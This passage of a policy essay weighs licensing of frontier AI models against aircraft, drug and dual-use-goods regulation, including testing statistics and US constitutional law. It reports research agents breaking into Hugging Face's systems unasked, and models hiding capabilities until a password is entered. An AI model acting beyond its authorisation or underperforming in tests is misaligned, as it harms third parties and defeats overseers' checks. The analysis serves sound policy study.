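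The incident does not show that an ordinary customer's agent would behave this way. OpenAI had told the models to attack software, though not Hugging Face's, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI believes the safeguards on those products would have prevented the break-in. In 56% of later simulations modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, targeted the surrounding systems. Astra never did, but OpenAI designed and ran those tests itself.

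Even with these qualifications, the break-in resembles an aircraft malfunction more than a misused spreadsheet. Like MCAS on the 737 MAX, the agents did something their operators had not asked for and did not want. But the comparison supports licensing less than it might seem, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to it.

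### Fixing faults after release

Companies usually release ordinary software with faults and correct them later. Correcting faults can be even easier with a frontier model, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once or withdraw it completely, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A developer usually can't remove an unwanted ability from a model the way a programmer fixes a faulty line of code. Instead, it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters, and these measures work only some of the time. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, an attacker who keeps trying may need only one success.

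An update can also make a model more dangerous. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while the older version completed it in 3. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. But the newer version also took over a second simulated network that no model had taken over before, so it probably was more capable. A regulator that approved the earlier version would have learned too little about the later one.

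Developers lose most of their control over a model once they publish its weights for anyone to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. A flaw in an open-weight model is in this respect harder to fix than one in an open-source browser, because browser users want the correction, while a criminal has no reason to replace a helpful model with a less helpful one.

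Frontier models are also making it riskier to rely on patches for other software. When a company publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack users who have not yet updated. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a similar result from October in *Open-weight models*, using GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. For six Firefox releases, the model turned published fixes into attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

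So "release now and patch later" is a weaker policy than it used to be, even for browsers. That may be an argument for faster updates and better testing of ordinary software, which the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already encourages. It also means a frontier model can impose costs on companies that never chose to use it.

### Few makers, free copies

Too many people write software for any authority to examine every program, but a much smaller group develops frontier models. In his essay against regulating AI development, Perault says that start-ups need massive computing resources, skilled staff and infrastructure to compete with the large developers. He offers this as a reason not to burden start-ups further, but it also implies that an authority would have to deal with only a handful of companies at the frontier.

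Copying is a bigger problem for supporters of licensing. A customer who uses a model on OpenAI's servers never receives a copy, but other developers soon publish the weights of models that can do similar things. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, while Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months in October. The US testing office CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. But CAISI found it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

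If these gaps persist, one government's refusal might delay a capability's wide availability by about half a year. Several leading open-weight developers, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are Chinese. An American regulator could ban companies from selling services based on their models, but it could hardly stop people from downloading the weights.

Half a year may still be valuable. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can run similar models without safeguards. The estimates also measure how quickly rivals caught up with models that were mostly already on the market, where rivals could study and partly imitate them. Rivals might have needed longer if a government had kept those models off the market, although nobody can say how much longer.

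Even developers that release their models' weights have begun to treat hacking ability as a reason for caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The White House's review framework may be missing the models that matter most here, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August that the framework covered certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

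### What a model adds to a search engine

Opponents of licensing often object that dangerous information was available long before chatbots. A person who wants to make a poison can consult a library or a search engine, so these opponents argue that regulators should count only a model's marginal risk, meaning the extra danger it creates. In their podcast, Perault, Casado and their a16z colleague Jai Ramaswamy argued that policymakers should concentrate on harmful uses until they understand AI's marginal risks better. This standard is sensible, because keeping a model off the market protects nobody if the model adds nothing to what criminals can already do.

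The best direct test of marginal risk comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, but participants used a harmless virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters.

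The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This supports the opponents, but less firmly than the headline numbers suggest, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

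The trial also ended in August 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using the models, but the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. The result probably justifies some scepticism about claims that chatbots had already enabled beginners to make viruses by mid-2025, but it is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

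In cybersecurity, a search engine is a poor comparison for frontier models because the models can supply skilled labour. A search engine may lead a user to a description of an attack, but someone with the right skills still has to carry it out. In AISI's tests, the models carried out the attack themselves, for a few hundred dollars or less. This matters because a shortage of skilled people is one of the limits on how many attacks criminals can attempt.

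Officials may also miss a large change if they compare each new model only with the one before it, because the change can build up through many small increases. On AISI's expert-level exercises, no model succeeded before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Sometimes the increase from one model to the next is itself large. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it in every completed attempt.

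Opponents still have two good answers. First, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might already have good tools and experienced friends. Second, any estimate of the danger the models add should subtract the protection they add. Working with Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025, and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

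It is hard to know whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Defenders get a head start if developers give them early access, but they have to fix every serious flaw and persuade users to update. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Such attacks show that criminals or foreign states are using the technology, but not how much it helps them.

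### A third comparison: dual-use goods

Leveson's definition of a safety-critical system depends on failure. A model that breaks into a hospital's network because a criminal asked it to has not failed in any ordinary sense, since it did what its user wanted. In this respect it resembles a dual-use good, a product with both legitimate and harmful uses, whose danger comes from what it can do when it works properly. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is both a fertiliser and an ingredient in bombs.

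AISI calls AI's cyber capabilities "dual use". The American government treated encryption similarly when it controlled exports by key length, and it used export law again in June for the order on Fable 5.

Governments usually deal with dual-use goods by controlling who can have them. In the EU, shops cannot sell concentrated ammonium nitrate to the general public, but farmers can still buy it, so officials do not need to decide whether the fertiliser is safe in general. OpenAI has introduced a private version of this approach. It planned to offer Astra widely but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then expand access for defenders.

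If frontier models are mainly dual-use goods, a government might do better to license certain users or abilities than to approve whole models. A biologist and a bank's security team could get different permissions for the same model. This would preserve most harmless uses, and a regulator would not have to give a single verdict on everything the model can do. It would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can check the credentials of everyone who downloads the weights.

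The comparison with encryption has other limits. Encryption mostly protects its user, and officials worried that it would stop them from reading criminals' messages. The software could not attack anyone, whereas in July OpenAI's agents looked for other companies' computers to break into. Officials could also measure encryption's strength by a single number. AISI has to let a model work for hours to find out what it can do, and may still underestimate it.

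In its plans for Astra, OpenAI says it must stop malicious people from using the model for attacks and stop the model from taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The first is the usual concern with dual-use goods, and the second is closer to the concern with aircraft software.

The best comparison therefore depends on the danger and on how people run the model. For everyday writing and research, a frontier model is much like other general information technology, and the biology trial gives some support for treating mid-2025 models the same way in the laboratory. For hacking on request, the dual-use comparison fits better. The safety-critical comparison is strongest for agents that work for long periods without supervision, although it relies heavily on one well-documented incident. Because people can use the same model in all these ways, it can belong in all three categories at once.

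| | Safety-critical product | General information technology | Dual-use good | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An airliner's flight controls | A spreadsheet | Strong encryption in the 1990s | GPT-6 Astra |
| Object | A finished product with a defined job | A tool for almost any task | An item that officials control for what it can do | A tool for almost any task, with a few especially dangerous abilities |
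| Source of hazard | A malfunction or a mistaken requirement | A user's error or crime | A capability in the wrong hands | Mostly a capability in the wrong hands, sometimes a malfunction |
| Who acts | The product, sometimes too fast for a person to step in | A person | A person | A person who uses a chatbot, or the model itself when it runs as an agent |
| Updates | Important changes usually need a new review | The maker can send them at any time | A stronger version may need new permission | Easy on the developer's servers, but nobody can force them on downloaded copies |
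| Number of makers | Few | Very many | Many for encryption, few for the fastest computers of the time | A handful at the frontier, with open-weight developers some months behind |

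## What would a regulator have to judge before approving a general-purpose model?

A medical device reviewer knows which patients a product is for, and an aircraft inspector knows what the software controls. A regulator approving a frontier model would not know how it would be used, because one customer might use it to write letters and another to break into a bank. Before looking at any evidence, the regulator would have to decide exactly what it was approving, which dangers counted and how much risk to accept. It would also need a rule for when a changed model had to be approved again.

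### A scheme copied from aircraft certification

Cole Salvador turned these decisions into a procedure in *Certified Safe*. He imagines a Federal AI Administration with authority over any model that its developer plans to train with more than 10^26 calculations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 executive order. No model had passed that threshold when he wrote in 2024. The procedure runs as follows:

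1. **Training authorisation.** The developer submits the model's design, training data, timetable and security measures. It also forecasts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts decides whether training may start.
2. **Monitored training.** The developer tests intermediate versions. If the results fall outside the forecast range, it must revise the forecast. The board can pause training, for example if the model matches the best existing systems only a third of the way through.
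3. **Certification basis.** During training, the regulator writes down the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
4. **Tests.** The developer runs the experiments and argues from the results. Officials get full access to the model and repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones.
5. **Deployment card.** The regulator lists the permitted ways to release the model. Any other release is illegal.
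6. **Supervision.** The developer reports incidents and repeats some tests, and officials inspect its sites.

Aircraft with unusual features have to meet special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32. Similarly, a model that turned out to be able to browse the web by itself might have to obey websites' instructions for automated visitors.

Salvador grades twelve practical challenges and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work on them:

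- A developer might use an unapproved model secretly inside the company, or swap in a different model after approval.
- Nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements.
- Nobody has reliable experiments for showing that a model meets them.
- A threshold based on computing power loses its meaning as developers learn to do more with less. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 one with 7 billion beat it on a standard test.
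- Delays might cost the United States its lead in AI.

The lack of complete requirements and reliable experiments is the most serious problem, because without them a regulator could follow the whole procedure and still learn little about the model's safety. The scheme does have one clear advantage over rules that apply only at release, which is that its training authorisation could have covered the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

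### What carries over from drugs

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts for *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws mainly on the FDA's rules for Class III medical devices. The FDA regulates these devices on much the same principles as drugs. The institute would keep the agency's approval gates, with one for every foundation model and another for high-risk applications. It would also keep the FDA's wide access to company information, the rule that developers must prove their products safe, and the FDA's endpoints, which are agreed measurements that a product has to reach.

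The institute accepts that devices have narrow uses and that regulators understand fairly well how devices can hurt people. Neither is true of foundation models. The institute therefore suggests light approval requirements at first, with strong disclosure rules, so that the regulator can learn before it sets firm thresholds. This is a sensible way to build expertise, but the public might trust an early approval more than the evidence justified.

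The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, is more doubtful about requiring approval for the underlying model. It thinks the FDA's approach applies most directly to finished applications, and that foundation models present "potentially intractable challenges". Like the Ada Lovelace Institute, it values premarket review because it requires the maker to prove safety rather than the public to prove harm.

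Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that drug companies follow the FDA's testing rules, and run more tests than they otherwise would, because the agency can refuse the approval they need to sell a drug. The companies also have a reason to keep the agency's trust, since they expect to return with new products. AI developers have a similar incentive because they replace their best models every year or so.

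Drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. A molecule stays the same from the laboratory to the pharmacy. Regulators know that many drugs damage the liver, and a trial with enough patients shows how often a particular drug does. Insurers, doctors and hospitals make it hard to sell an unapproved medicine unnoticed. Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles to similar approval for AI are enforcement and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks.

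They leave open the possibility of approval. American drug law began in 1906 with powers that applied only after a drug was on sale, and approval developed over decades as pharmacology and statistics improved. But they admit that if AI regulation is left to develop the same way, the worst harms might leave no chance to learn from them.

Most of the later American proposals do not ask officials to judge the model itself. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports this approach because rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while rules written too late may leave people exposed. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Auditors under the FRONTIER Act would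 also mainly judge a company's practices.

But a company can follow good practices and still build a dangerous model. *Trust but Verify* itself predicts that many governments will want confidence in a developer's testing before they allow a release. These proposals may produce useful evidence for an approval system, but they don't replace the detailed procedure in *Certified Safe*.

### Weights, safeguards or the whole service

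A developer can sell the same weights in several ways. It might offer the public a chat app with strict filters, let other companies adapt the model, and give security firms a version with fewer limits. The regulator has to decide which of these it is judging.

| Object of approval | What officials would examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | What the model can do without safeguards | Whether filters and monitoring make the product safe |
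| The weights and safeguards | How hard it is to get dangerous help | Who the customers are and which tools they connect |
| The whole service | The model, safeguards, tools, customers and monitoring | Other uses of the same weights, including by thieves |

*Certified Safe* focuses on the model itself, but the deployment card permits only named forms of release, so in practice the regulator would be approving something close to a service. That is probably the right choice for hacking risks. GPT-6 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network with its safeguards off, so a strict regulator that looked only at the weights would have to refuse it to everyone.

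Officials would still need to look at how the developer protects the weights. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but a thief could steal the weights of a rejected model and run it.

### A substitute for intended use

Instead of judging a model by its intended use, a regulator could use a list of severe hazards. It would ask whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company, whatever its developer advertised. A regulator could also use a capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. It could combine the two, using the threshold to choose which models to examine and the hazards to decide what to look for.

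*Certified Safe* asks for a broader list that also includes harms such as bias and misinformation. Each requirement should be specific and testable, and together they should cover everything that matters. These aims conflict. A maximum score on a bias test is easy to check, but a model could pass and still discriminate in ways the test doesn't cover. Salvador warns that precise requirements can give an illusion of safety, and suggests that early versions rely more on general principles.

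Judging completeness is even harder. Carpenter and Ezell describe the "Lucretius problem", the mistaken belief that nothing worse can happen than what already has. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator of frontier models would have far less history to draw on.

Approval based on a short list of severe hazards would leave out other real dangers, but officials might be able to judge whether a model poses the ones on the list.

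### How much risk to accept

The FAA requires that a commercial space launch have an expected number of casualties of no more than 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches. Engineers can estimate where debris would fall and how many people are underneath. *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody can make comparable estimates for most dangers from frontier AI. It suggests that a regulator might manage without them by ruling out clearly unacceptable risks and making developers reduce the rest as far as is reasonably practicable.

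Drug regulators also weigh risks against benefits, so they accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. The patient who takes the drug gets both the benefit and the risk. With a frontier model, a programmer may get the benefit while a hospital on another continent bears the risk, so the regulator can't leave the choice to the customer.

To interpret a failure rate, officials also need to know how often people will try to cause a failure. If a service received 1,000 malicious requests a day and failed on one in 10,000, it would let one through about every ten days. That might be tolerable if the result were a convincing scam email, but not if it were a working attack on a power grid.

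### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose testers want to show that a model gives dangerous help less than once in 10,000 requests. They choose requests at random, and the model handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The testers can rule out that rate with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

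The last step works for small p because ln(1 − p) is then almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

For simple questions, 30,000 trials are quite feasible. Tests of agents are much more expensive. At $168 a trial, the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the AI Security Institute's hardest network, the totals would be roughly:

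| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Cost at $168 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $500 billion |

China can use samples of about 1,000 test questions partly because its pass mark is only 90%.

Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate failure rates as low as aircraft require. They argued that backup programs wouldn't solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the programs fail independently, which testing couldn't establish either.

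The same objection applies to layers of AI safeguards. If a model wrongly complies once in 100 attempts and a filter misses one dangerous answer in 100, together they fail once in 10,000 only if the two failures are unrelated. But a request written in an obscure code might get past both.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program works. Developers of frontier models have less of this evidence than developers of ordinary software.

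### Why attackers break the formula

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are independent and that testers choose requests the way future users will. Attackers instead choose the requests most likely to work. If one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a random sample of 30,000 would miss all such phrasings about 97% of the time. But an attacker can search for one, perhaps with another AI model's help, then use it repeatedly and post it online. For anyone who has seen the post, the failure rate may be close to 100%.

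By the same formula, if each of an attacker's attempts independently has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A simple program could send that many requests unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

Testers can respond by measuring effort instead of counting failures. A regulator might learn, for example, that 20 specialists each spent 100 hours without finding a reliable way around the safeguards. The regulator could use that result to judge the risk from attackers with similar skills and time, but not from a better-funded intelligence service. Carpenter and Ezell add that such teams tend to test scenarios people have already imagined.

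A model may also behave better during tests than in use. According to *Certified Safe*, researchers have shown that a developer could make a model appear less capable until someone enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to emit less during emissions tests. This risk is one reason officials would need full access to the model and some tests of their own.

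### Changes after approval

Carpenter and Ezell point out that a customer can alter a model's risks by training it further or connecting it to new software. Requiring a new approval for every change would stop developers from fixing problems quickly, but if no change required one, the original tests would soon be out of date.

In *Certified Safe*, a developer that retrains a model during the review must repeat a large sample of the tests. After approval, the developer can retrain the model to fix a safety problem without interrupting the service, but it must notify the regulator and, if the change is significant, repeat some tests. Periodic testing continues even if the developer changes nothing, because new tools can make an old model more capable.

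A workable rule might require a new approval when a model's dangerous capabilities rise above the tested level, or when the developer weakens a safeguard or offers a new form of access. For a stricter filter, the developer would only have to notify the regulator. Developers could also get some updates approved in advance, as medical device makers do with change control plans.

Promises of later testing are a poor substitute for evidence before release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

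### One hazard and one form of access

Suppose a developer seeks approval for a coding agent, and the regulator examines only one hazard, that the agent could help someone break into computer systems. The developer runs the agent on its own servers and offers it only to companies whose identity it has checked. Customers cannot download or retrain the model.

The safety case might claim that a customer with the skills and time of the test teams cannot get substantial help in breaking into systems it does not control, and that the agent will not attack such systems on its own. The developer would support this with four narrower claims:

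1. **The agent resists requests for attacks.** Outside specialists spend 2,000 hours trying to get around its safeguards and find no reliable method.
2. **The developer stops persistent attackers in time.** Testers secretly attempt 300 attacks through ordinary accounts, and the developer closes every account before the attack succeeds. By the 3/p rule, it misses fewer than 1% of attacks, but only of attacks like these.
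3. **The agent cannot connect to other people's systems.** Separate software blocks every address that the customer has not proved it controls.
4. **Outsiders cannot easily steal the weights.** Independent security experts try to break in and fail.

The block on connections is the easiest safeguard to verify, because engineers can test it without predicting what the model will do. It guards against an agent that attacks somebody unprompted, but much less against a criminal customer, who could copy code from the agent and run it elsewhere. The developer therefore still needs the other safeguards.

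The case would not cover biological weapons, bad medical advice, discrimination or the developer's own use of the model, so it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved that last kind of use. If criminals could download an equally capable model, the case also would not show that refusing to approve the product would protect anyone.

The regulator would then write the assumed context into the approval. Each assumption needs a check and a consequence:

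| Assumption | How the regulator checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only verified companies have access | Officials try to open accounts with false identities | The developer stops accepting customers until it fixes its checks |
| The agent connects only to the customer's systems | Testers set up forbidden targets and inspect the connection logs | The developer switches off the agent's network access |
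| Safeguards and monitoring stay on | Officials run secret attack drills every month | The developer suspends the service |
| Customers use the approved model | Officials compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with the approved copy | The approval lapses |
| The model is no better at hacking than in the tests | Testers repeat the main tests every three months with the latest tools | The developer must apply again |

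These limits give the regulator a question it can investigate, but they make the product less general. Neither a student learning to program nor a company that wanted to run the model on its own computers could use it. The developer would have to submit a separate application, with different evidence, for each of those forms of access.

The fingerprint can show that two files match, but not that the developer's servers are running the approved one. *Certified Safe* suggests hardware that could help verify this, but treats the risk of a developer secretly substituting another model as an unsolved problem and relies partly on whistleblowers.

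Even this narrow approval would need permanent staff to run the drills and repeat the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that an AI regulator should have at least as much money as regulators of other dangerous industries, and notes that Britain's nuclear regulator employs about 700 people. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies, but it would have to compete with them for people who know how to test their models.

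## Does the lack of a precedent count against approving frontier models?

Even a narrow approval requirement, covering one hazard from one coding agent, would be new in the United States. Its novelty might make it unlawful. The novelty might also be a reason for caution, if governments left general-purpose software alone for decades because they knew that requiring approval would work badly. But companies also sold drugs, aircraft and medical devices without approval until governments first required it.

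### How courts treat a new kind of power

American judges sometimes count a law's novelty against the government. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board to regulate auditors. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members, and only for good cause. The president could likewise remove the commissioners only for good cause. An accounting firm and a campaign group challenged this arrangement and lost in the appeals court. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Co. Accounting Oversight Board* (2008), writing that "never before in American history" had one independent agency controlled the heads of another in this way.

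Strauss (2009), a law professor at Columbia, warned that accepting these arguments in full would cast doubt on a wide range of government institutions. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court nonetheless sided with Kavanaugh and treated the missing precedent as a sign of a constitutional problem. The vote was five to four, and the Court objected to the board members' double protection from removal (SCOTUSblog, *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*), but the board itself survived. Hans Bader, a lawyer at a free-market group, complained that the Court had left much of the 2002 law standing (Bader, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*).

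The case therefore concerned who could fire the regulators, not what they regulated. It might be an obstacle if Congress created an AI licensing body independent of the president, but probably not if Congress gave licensing to the Commerce Department.

Novelty can also count against an act of Congress. In the 2012 case on President Obama's health care law, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that novelty was not necessarily fatal. He did count it against the requirement to buy health insurance, because Congress had never used its power over commerce to make people buy something, but the requirement survived as a tax. Requiring approval for frontier models would be a less unusual use of the commerce power. Congress has barred companies from selling new drugs without review since 1938, and a court would probably find that comparison more useful than a search for past approval requirements for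 general-purpose software.

Agencies face a harder test when they find new powers in old statutes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that, under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a matter of great political or economic importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to push power companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court decided that the phrase did not clearly authorize the agency to restructure the energy market. Judges in such cases also doubt that Congress granted a power if the agency has had the statute for decades without claiming that power.

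Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could require approval of frontier models:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but cannot enforce them.
- The FDA and the FAA can regulate AI in medical products and aircraft, but not the models behind it.
- The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to make developers report on large models, exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

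A new act of Congress would mostly remove this objection, because the doctrine is a way of reading statutes. If Congress plainly authorized an agency to block a model's release, judges would have little left to infer about the agency's power. The act would still have to give the agency a principle to follow, and the agency would have to support its tests with evidence.

The agency would also have to move faster than agencies normally do. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule, the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months. Congress could shorten the process by exempting the agency from White House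 review, and courts sometimes let agencies skip public comment in urgent cases.

### Encryption code as speech

The First Amendment might forbid an approval requirement even if Congress wrote the law clearly. The encryption export licences of the 1990s are the nearest American precedent for licensing software, but they also led to the best-known cases on software and free speech, which could be used to challenge the new law.

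As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point about the export rules. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is very hard to reverse. Snuffle showed how to build encryption around a hash function, which made the distinction look absurd. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export his source code, his instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later dropped its claim over the paper.

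In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein, holding that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They faced no firm deadline once they had referred an application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

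Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics sometimes use it to communicate. The majority kept its ruling narrow, writing "We do not hold that all software is expressive" and giving no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a computer can run directly.

People still cite this opinion as proof that code is speech, but it lasted less than five months. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The government then relaxed its rules. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and Bernstein lost in July 2003, when the trial judge ruled that he had no standing to sue.

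Peter Junger's case set a more durable precedent. Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his students. Officials let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled code.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. National security can outweigh free speech, but the government has to show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce that harm. Because the export rules Junger challenged had just changed, the judges sent the case back without deciding whether they were lawful. The ruling still binds the lower federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

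Neither case established that the government may never license software. But after *Junger*, a court might treat a licensing requirement for a model as a restriction on speech and demand that the government give a good reason for it.

### Which parts of a model are speech?

Mark and Scher apply these cases to frontier models. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so the paper is not neutral about the need for controls. It does take the constitutional objections seriously, and it separates three things that a licence might affect:

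| Part of the model | Does the First Amendment protect it? | Mark and Scher's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for training and running it | Probably | People write them, read them and discuss them |
| Weights | Probably not | They instruct a machine, and people do not use them to exchange ideas |
| Outputs | Probably, as the speech of the person using the model | People use models to express themselves, and listeners have rights too |

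The argument about weights is less secure than presented. It relies on a comparison to object code and on the claim that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code. The panel left that question open, and the court later withdrew the opinion. The comparison is still reasonable, since nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. But refusing a licence for the weights would also stop people from using the model to write, so a court could still address the speech question by considering the model's outputs.

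Mark and Scher think that even if the First Amendment covered the whole model, a licensing requirement could be constitutional if it included clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The encryption rules failed largely because they lacked such safeguards. The White House's secret 2026 review framework, which offers developers no appeal, would have similar weaknesses if Congress made it compulsory without changing it.

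A court would also ask whether the licence depended on the content of a model's output. Testing whether an agent breaks into other people's computers mostly concerns conduct, but testing whether a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen concerns the content of its answers. The government normally needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn restriction to regulate content. Mark and Scher expect national security to be a sufficient reason. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

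That seems plausible for biological weapons. It is much less plausible for a licence that also covered misinformation, as the aviation-style scheme in *Certified Safe* would, because Mark and Scher know of no precedent for restricting speech on that ground. A licence limited to a short list of severe hazards would therefore be easier to defend under the Constitution.

### What long practice can teach

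An approval rule could be lawful and still be a mistake. Long practice can contain knowledge that no legislator could have worked out in advance. Thierer relies partly on this idea when he credits the freedom of the 1990s for the success of American internet companies.

Dickinson (2026) makes a broader version of the case in *Law Proofing the Future* (Harvard Journal on Legislation). He argues that the general law of contracts, injuries, property and crime can already deal with new technology. Fraud law, for example, still applies when a chatbot writes the fraudulent letter. Judges develop these rules one real dispute at a time, while legislators have to guess how a technology will evolve and what people will do with it.

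Dickinson describes a pattern in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then demand a law against it. His examples include the printing press, comic books, radio and video games. He thinks laws written for one technology tend to go out of date, because revising rules is so slow and risky that agencies stop trying. He thinks such laws also tend to favour large companies. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

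He opposes new law only when it isn't "rare, modest, and general". Approval of frontier models would be none of these, so his argument fully applies to it.

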